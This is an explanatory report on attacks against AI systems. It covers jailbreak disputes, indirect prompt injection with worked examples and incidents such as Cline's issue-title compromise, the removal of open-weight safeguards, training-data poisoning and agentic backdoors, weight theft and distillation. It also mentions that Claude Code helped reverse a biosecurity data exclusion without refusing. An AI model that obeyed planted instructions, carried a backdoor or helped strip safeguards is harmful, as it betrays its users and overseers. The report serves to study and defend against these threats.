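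Soon after the launch, a person known as Pliny the Liberator, who has a reputation for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on several sensitive topics, including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots along with what they said were the model's internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers Pliny's claims and Anthropic's response.

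Anthropic replied that none of this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous, such as developing a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all large language models. The strongest protection against the worst risks comes from the classifiers, which a user still has to get past after talking the model out of a refusal. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published answers. In SecurityWeek's account, it did not say where they came from. At launch, however, the system passed sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and if the answers came from that model, the safeguard had worked as intended. According to Anthropic,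 the remaining answers contained only general information available in public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

Pliny's reputation depends on breaking new models quickly, and Anthropic had just launched a product on the strength of its safeguards, so both had something to gain from their version. Outsiders have Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's account of its private records. Anthropic's review may also have missed some successful jailbreaks, because a company searching its records will find only those it can recognise. Still, the two claims are compatible. Pliny may well have made the model say things it was trained to refuse, and the classifiers may have blocked what they were built to block.

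### What counts as success

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "jailbreak". The loosest standard counts any text the developer's rules forbid, and Pliny probably succeeded by the loosest standard. NIST's category of misuse enablement is close to this standard because it covers any restriction the owner has imposed. A stricter standard requires the forbidden answer to be accurate enough to help the attacker. The strictest requires help that the attacker could not have obtained elsewhere, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for in its reply to Pliny.

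| Test or claim | Forbidden text | Accurate help | Help unavailable elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, universal jailbreaks | Yes, on every system tested | Yes, close to a similar model without safeguards | Not measured |
| GAO, covert test | Yes, on all four chatbots | Yes in GAO's judgement, with some errors | Not in the individual facts; GAO says the plans came faster |
| Pliny's claims about Fable 5 | Yes, according to Pliny | Disputed | No, according to Anthropic |

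The loosest standard is easy to apply, because a computer can check thousands of answers for compliance in an afternoon. But under this standard, a vague paragraph about explosives counts the same as a working design. The second standard requires experts, and GAO found that they may be unable to check an answer fully without doing something dangerous themselves. The third requires a comparison with people who have only books and search engines. It comes closest to measuring harm, but a company can also use it to dismiss almost any failure, since most of what a chemist knows is available in libraries.

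GAO's results show why the third standard is hard to apply. In the public summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new", but it is concerned that the chatbots combined the information into viable plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so they did not measure how long the investigators would have needed without one. The argument is still reasonable, because an attacker with little time or expertise may be unable to tell which of a thousand public documents are correct and relevant. For that person, the selection is a large part of the help. Anthropic's answer to Pliny, that the facts were already public, would not meet this objection if Pliny's screenshots had contained a complete plan, but the company says they contained general information.

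The result also depends on whether evaluators grade single answers or what a user has obtained by the end. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policies, a failure rate of less than one per cent. Brinsa observes that nearly every answer passes when graded separately, whereas GAO assessed what the investigators had obtained by the end. An attacker can assemble a plan from answers that are mostly unobjectionable on their own, so a developer that grades single answers may record a near-perfect score for a conversation that produced a viable plan.

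## How can outsiders take over an AI agent that someone else is using?

GAO's investigators had to open accounts and argue with each chatbot, but an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection only needs to put text where someone else's agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page, a product review or a comment in shared software code. If the attack works, the agent follows the attacker's instructions with the permissions its user gave it.

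### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the agent has fetched as a single sequence of text. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in that sequence. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to give priority to the real instructions. But the document's words still influence the prediction, and nothing in this process guarantees that the model will treat them only as material to read, not as instructions to follow.

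Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant every morning to summarise her unread email. The assistant can open and archive messages and add entries to her calendar. One of today's messages is a newsletter from an office chair company, in which the author asks AI assistants to add a product demonstration to the reader's calendar.

The assistant opens the messages, and its software adds their text to the sequence below Maria's request. The model should only summarise the newsletter. If it produces a calendar command instead, the software carries it out, because it cannot distinguish a command that came from Maria from one that came from the newsletter. Maria then has an appointment with a chair salesman on Thursday, and her summary may not mention it. If the assistant could also forward messages or pay bills, a more malicious sender could try to use those tools in the same way.

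Maria is the victim, although the harmful command came from her own assistant. Safeguards that look for malicious users won't detect the attack, because her request was innocent. She may not notice it either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and that the full record of its actions is usually too long and complex for a person to inspect.

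Refusal training does little against this kind of attack because it teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, and a request to add a calendar entry, which the assistant does for Maria several times a week, is harmless. The request is wrong only because of who made it, and the model has to infer that from text the attacker partly controls. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0 per cent. Models that withstood an attack therefore mostly did so without explicitly refusing.

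### The comparison with SQL injection

Security specialists recognised that the attack resembled a much older flaw in programs that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. For example, a website might ask for a customer's name and paste whatever the customer types into a database command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database execute it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there.

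Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the command and the customer's name to the database separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command, whatever it contains. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

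In both SQL injection and prompt injection, a system executes something that it should have treated as data. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, telling the recruiter's AI scoring system to approve it. Parameterised queries can prevent SQL injection because database engines already process commands and values differently. Current language models make no such distinction. Developers can label outside text, train models to disregard instructions in it, or try to detect attacks, but David C thinks all of these methods try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. The NCSC article therefore warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

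David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", which leaves its users to manage a risk they can't remove. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

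This argument about guarantees gives good reason to expect that some attacks will keep working on models built like today's, but no way to estimate how many. A model that acted on one planted instruction in a million would still lack the boundary that a database has, but most people would be happy to use it.

### The Agent Security Challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first large measurement of how often attacks on AI agents succeed, taken from a public competition in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-teaming contests, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, which calls it the Agent Security Challenge. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a medical office or an online shop. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more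 than 62,000 (roughly 3.4 per cent) succeeded.

Participants could attack the agent directly, by talking to it, or plant text in material it would read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap was wider for attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so the two groups of attacks were not matched, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

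Every model fell to at least one attack on every kind of behaviour tested. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models.

The weak link between ability and resistance to attack mentioned earlier (an R² of 0.097) comes from this competition. The UK AI Security Institute measured ability by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and resistance by how often selected attacks succeeded. This R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, which chance could easily produce with some twenty models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but was not proportionately more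 robust. Attacks also succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar abilities.

### Human and automated attackers in 2026

Gray Swan's next competition dealt only with planted text and had stricter criteria for winning. An attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, which resembles Maria's, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a spoofed marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

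Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between capability and vulnerability was again weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Within the Claude family, however, more capable models were more robust, which fits the view that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

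These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 27.1 per cent of 2025, because the later contest counted attempts rather than sessions and also required concealment. Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for agents that take a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who emails Maria has neither advantage. But at a rate of 0.5 per cent, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and a spammer can easily send more than 200 emails.

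Attackers can also reuse successful attacks against other models. The competition's selected set included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who defeats the best-protected model may therefore be able to defeat many of the others with little extra effort.

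By the autumn of 2026, old attacks from this competition had nearly stopped working on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one per cent of them worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Some of this progress may be limited to these particular attacks, because Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, lists material from Gray Swan among the prompt-injection scenarios used in training.

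Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used groups of AI agents to search for new attacks on seven models in 100 simulated scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The planted request was always for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. They used harmless actions to test whether a model notices that a request came from the wrong source, because a model that refuses to send a password to a stranger may only have recognised the danger. The following table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker.

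| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted every try |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models that do well on standard tests of ability. Ability did help attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini Flash models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario, and its resistance fell to 87 per cent only when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. If that pattern holds, a model that is safe today may become vulnerable without changing, because attackers will have better models next year.

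The table probably overstates the danger to people who use Google's products. The Gemini models ran without the extra defences Google places around them, and the attacking agents learned the result of each try, which someone sending email from outside normally can't. In a separate test with those defences switched on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Because the attacker and the scenarios also differed, the two results don't show how much the defences contributed.

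### Incidents in real products

Anyone can report a fault in Cline, a coding agent, by opening an "issue" on its public GitHub page, and the project used an AI bot to sort these reports. According to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker put an instruction in an issue's title and the bot acted on it, which let the attacker obtain a credential for publishing Cline's software.

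On 17 February 2026, someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library from which programmers install software. For about eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, a separate agent, without asking for it. There were around 4,000 downloads. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and that the altered package contained no malicious code, while the blog post stresses that OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on. Both descriptions can be right, but the attacker could have installed something worse.

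Cline withdrew the package, revoked the credential and published a corrected version the same day. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline also removed the AI sorting bot from its workflow and replaced the permanent publishing credential with a system that doesn't depend on long-lived secrets. In a statement recorded by the AI Incident Database, a researcher who had confirmed the flaw says he tested it only on a copy of the project. Cline refers to the attacker only as an unauthorised party.

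In the second case, the planted text came from a company that the user was paying. Early in December 2026, a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun returning errors that contained a long passage in English addressed to AI agents. The passage included a request for the computer's login name, the user's email address for code contributions, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer's ordinary cloud queries did not require any of this information. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes the developer's checks, which pointed to the company's own servers as the source, not a tampered copy of the tool.

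Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests from an agent. It also said that it would have used the details only for security, and promised to stop sending countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully match the developer's report that a single request triggered the text, although an earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account. He sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any data.

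Other cases are flaws that attackers could have exploited but are not known to have. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported that files an attacker had prepared could make Amazon's Kiro agent leak sensitive data once a user opened them and sent the agent a message.

Nobody has a good count of real attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google has searched for planted instructions in a collection of two to three billion web pages a month, excluding social media. Most of the prompt injections Google found were false alarms, examples that researchers and teachers had published to explain the technique. A search of public pages also can't find instructions sent by private email.

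### Limiting what an agent can do

Even if some injections will always succeed, designers can limit the damage they do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check its output before anything executes it, as they would check code from a stranger. The checks should be ordinary software with fixed rules, because an injection that works on the first language model could also work on a second.

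David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. The chair company can send Maria a message but can't open her calendar or read her other mail, so while the assistant is reading the newsletter, it should only be able to write a summary for her. The planted request might still distort the summary, but it couldn't create an appointment. Under the same rule, Cline's bot could have labeled an issue written by a stranger, but it couldn't have accessed anything that led to the publishing credential.

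This restriction makes the assistant less useful. Maria would probably like the assistant to accept a client's invitation, but the invitation is also text from an outsider, so under a strict version of the rule she has to accept it herself. The restriction also has to last as long as the outside text remains in the model's sequence, so once the assistant has opened a message from a stranger, it can't send email for Maria in the same session.

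Designers can recover some of this usefulness by having the agent ask the user to approve sensitive actions. That works well for a bank transfer once a week. But if the agent asks fifty times a day, the user may start approving requests without reading them. An agent that needs constant supervision also saves little work.

They can also settle the steps of a task before the agent reads anything from outside. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs, which separate untrusted text from the part of the system that chooses actions, and David C points to an early one that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. If Maria asks the agent to add all the meetings in today's email to her calendar, the system can plan to find the messages, extract a date and a title from each, and create the entries. An attacker's message could supply a false date, but it couldn't add a step that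 forwards her mail.

Such a plan is possible only if Maria's request determines the steps. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The setup instructions are in a file written by the project's developers, so the assistant has to follow an outsider's text to do its job, and a planted line in that file looks like one more step. A designer can forbid the assistant to run commands from the file, but then the user has to do the setup. Or the assistant can run them in a sandbox, an environment without access to the user's other files and passwords. This contains the damage, but the user then has to decide what may leave the sandbox, and the project may not work properly without the files it was meant to use.

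There is less evidence for these measures than their popularity suggests. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack on agents, but researchers had directly assessed whether the safeguard worked in only 278 of them. Even among those, strong protection was uncommon. The case for limiting privileges rests mainly on the sound argument that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, but that argument doesn't show how much ordinary work the agent can still do under the limits. Where the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

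## Can safeguards be removed or corrupted in the model itself?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a model as its developer released it. Other attackers change the model's parameters or obtain a copy that runs outside the developer's control. The only safeguards left on such a copy are those the developer built into its parameters.

### Altering an open-weight model

Someone who wants to alter an open-weight model can download it and retrain it. They need computing power, which they can rent, some examples of the behaviour they want, and enough skill to run a training program. Many people can skip these steps by using a model that someone else has altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

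The developer of an open-weight model can release a classifier with it, but the classifier is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can choose not to run the classifier. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes outside filters as trivial to disable.

A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its parameters, so a user can't leave it out, but training it away takes little effort. Refusal training leaves the model's abilities in place, including its knowledge of chemistry and programming, so someone who wants to undo that training only has to weaken a tendency that the developer added with comparatively few examples.

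*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys research from several years ago showing that safety training can be undone with little money or data. One team did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and another team needed only about a hundred training examples. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its refusals by accident.

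Developers have looked for training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. Many of these are forms of unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers broke some of the most advanced methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and concludes that these methods had obscured the knowledge rather than removed it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that some protections designed to resist retraining also fail against simple attacks that involve no retraining. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo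 any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore realistically hope only to make removing them burdensome.

A developer who discovers a problem in an open-weight model after release can't take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because it can't stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

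The risk from removing an open-weight model's safeguards depends on how capable the model is. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Classifiers on a closed model may therefore delay criminals' access to a given level of hacking ability by only about half a year.

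*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open release would be misdirected, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models too. Researchers had compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, but a weaker one for treating the two kinds of release as equally risky. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it, whereas the developer of an open model can't do any of this once the model is on someone else's computer.

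Still, removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. Such attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose developers would be more likely to notice attempts to probe them directly.

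### Poisoning the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text designed to teach the model some unwanted behaviour and hopes the developer collects it. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or access to the developer's computers. Usually the goal is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the developer may release the model without noticing the backdoor.

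Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model, so large models would be well protected by their size. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. In this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the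 model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. If the pattern holds for bigger models, adding more training data will not protect a developer and will give an attacker more places to plant the same few hundred documents.

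Anthropic points out that attackers were already held back mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a developer's training set, which limits the practical importance of this result. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always have made the page longer. Developers also have an advantage in timing, because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. But if 250 documents are enough, inspection has to be very good, since a filter that catches 99 per cent of a large poisoning campaign may still miss 250 documents.

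The gibberish backdoor is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour, because gibberish is easy to produce and measure. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether it survived the safety training that commercial models later go through. In a smaller experiment with a different harmless backdoor, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers separately tested a harmful behaviour by poisoning the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model would answer harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An outsider would find this attack harder to carry out, because fine-tuning data is usually private. They might have to infiltrate a contractor that supplies it.

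Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models during the first stage of training, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer when a prompt contained a trigger. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. Safety training and the other later stages barely changed this figure. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

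This shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but the attacker in the experiment needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1 per cent share was about half a million. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger, the attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent at the higher dose. They trained only one model at each of the lower doses, so the exact figures are uncertain. We therefore can't assume that the fixed number of documents that worked for gibberish would also work for harmful actions. The trend with model size is more worrying, because the success rate with the stronger trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest, and commercial models are much larger still.

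### Stealing the parameters

An attacker who steals a closed model's parameters can escape the developer's safeguards just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, security researchers Lahav and Nevo summarize the consequence as "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Even if a developer solved every problem of safety training, a single break-in could undo the benefit.

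Someone who steals a model may not have to remove any refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that AI companies keep some models for their own use, including versions without refusal training, which staff use for safety research, and versions deliberately trained to show how dangerous a model could become. The essay argues that companies should protect these models more strictly than the ones they sell.

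*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard work on the subject. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the systems that hold a model's parameters. Almost anyone could carry out some of them, such as leaving an infected USB stick in a company car park. Others require the resources of a state. China, for example, requires companies operating there to report newly discovered software flaws to the government, which gives its hackers more flaws to exploit than any single organisation could find.

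The RAND report defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. Levels 1 and 2 cover the less capable attackers. At level 3, a company can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At level 4, it can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. At level 5, RAND says more cautiously that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of the operations those organisations treat as top priorities.

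*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which would mean they could probably protect their models from a criminal gang but not from a determined state. The essay is one commentator's judgement, not an audit, and outsiders can see only part of what companies do. It also notes some stronger measures, such as Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network. The parameters of a large model make a very big file, so these limits slow down a theft and give defenders more time to notice it.

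The essay also cites lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, according to press reports, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Using a model is much less serious than copying its parameters, because the company can cut off access. But both incidents suggest weaknesses that a more capable attacker might exploit.

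In a later report, RAND considers the methods that companies use to build their models, which are even harder to guard than the parameters. A company can keep parameters on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of its staff, and an employee can reveal them in conversation. A competitor who learned them could build a similar model and choose its own safeguards, though this would still take a great deal of computing power.

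### Copying a model through its answers

To distill a model, an attacker needs only a customer's ability to send requests and read the answers, which they then use to train another model. The new model has no classifiers unless the attacker adds them, and it learns to refuse only if the training examples include refusals.

The copy is usually incomplete. If the original model's safeguards block a topic, the copier gets no answers about it to train on. But a copy can learn general skill in programming or scientific reasoning mostly from harmless answers, which a developer can hardly refuse to give. The copier can then add specialised material from elsewhere. Many legitimate businesses also send large numbers of requests, so the developer can't tell from volume alone what a customer intends to do with the answers.

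RAND's researchers warned about this kind of copying before it became a public dispute. Lahav and Nevo note that in early 2025, OpenAI claimed the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to create its best-known model.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of unauthorised copying are allegations by companies that compete with the accused. Both companies can see which accounts sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked. These records can be strong evidence that someone was collecting answers on a large scale, and they may connect the accounts to a particular developer. They don't show what the developer did with the answers or how much of the new model's ability came from them. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some AI-generated text may have entered R1's data, but this doesn't prove the charge either, because so much of this text is on the web that a model can learn from a competitor's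 answers without anyone intending to copy them. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's training records to settle the matter. Distillation itself is known to work, and developers routinely use it on their own models.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Safety training and unlearning mostly leave dangerous knowledge in a model, so developers of open-weight models have tried to keep their models from learning it by filtering the data before the first stage of training. An attacker who gets the parameters would then have to teach the model the missing subject, which should take much more work than removing its tendency to refuse.

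In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing material related to biological weapons from the training data. Keyword lists and a classifier together removed about 8 to 9 per cent of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part. The filtered models did worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute, another partner in the research, described filtering as more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added after training.

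Anthropic got a more modest result the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent, without affecting its useful abilities.

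Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole field of science, but does little about simpler tendencies such as producing toxic text. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much data they remove. Hacking knowledge is particularly difficult to filter because so much of it is dual use. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed less than 1 per cent as much computing as training, but it removed many harmless documents.

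Ten thousand steps of retraining is far more than a few hundred, but it is still inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that an attacker could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. This assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a language model and already has a suitable collection of dangerous text, and obtaining the text may be the hardest part. Filtering also can't stop a capable model from using information that someone puts in the prompt, so an attacker may not need to retrain the model at all.

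Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering works better in specialised biological models. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and researchers use it for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. Someone might misuse such a model to help design a dangerous virus. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

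Filtering reduced the models' performance on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the unfiltered models got larger, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, this was the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse.

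Further training on the proteins that had been filtered out then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost less than $80. In a summary published on 26 October 2026, the institute described filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The model with 3 billion parameters needed three to six times as much computing as the one with 650 million, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models, although nobody has tested that. Maiwald and colleagues measured only how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and there is no accepted method for translating such scores into a risk of harm.

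Removing safeguards may also take less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without expertise in biology who used Claude Code to retrain Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left certain viruses out of the training data. The person effectively reversed that exclusion in one weekend, and Claude Code never refused to help. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4 per cent of notable biological models that aren't language models have any safeguards to remove, compared with 95 per cent of the leading language models.

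Some researchers are trying a variation for developers who want to serve both the public and trusted scientists. During training, the researchers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before public release. One training run then produces two models, and only approved users get the complete one. The developer still has to keep the complete model from being stolen.

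Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly became worse at those families and did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others. An attacker trying to restore the ability therefore needs sequences from the family that was removed. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so controlling the data would help mainly with sequences that laboratories have yet to publish.

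## Can a safeguard be turned against the people it protects?

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards by stealing or retraining it, but can also leave a safeguard in place and use it against the people it protects. Many websites, for example, lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops thieves from guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a customer's username lock that customer out by typing wrong passwords on purpose. AI safeguards can similarly be used to cause harm while working as designed.

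### Blocking legitimate users

False positives are normally accidents that mildly inconvenience honest users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could cause them deliberately. In their main experiments, the attacker can add a short piece of text to someone else's requests, for instance by tampering with a template that a program wraps around each question. The safeguard checks the added text and the harmless question together and blocks both.

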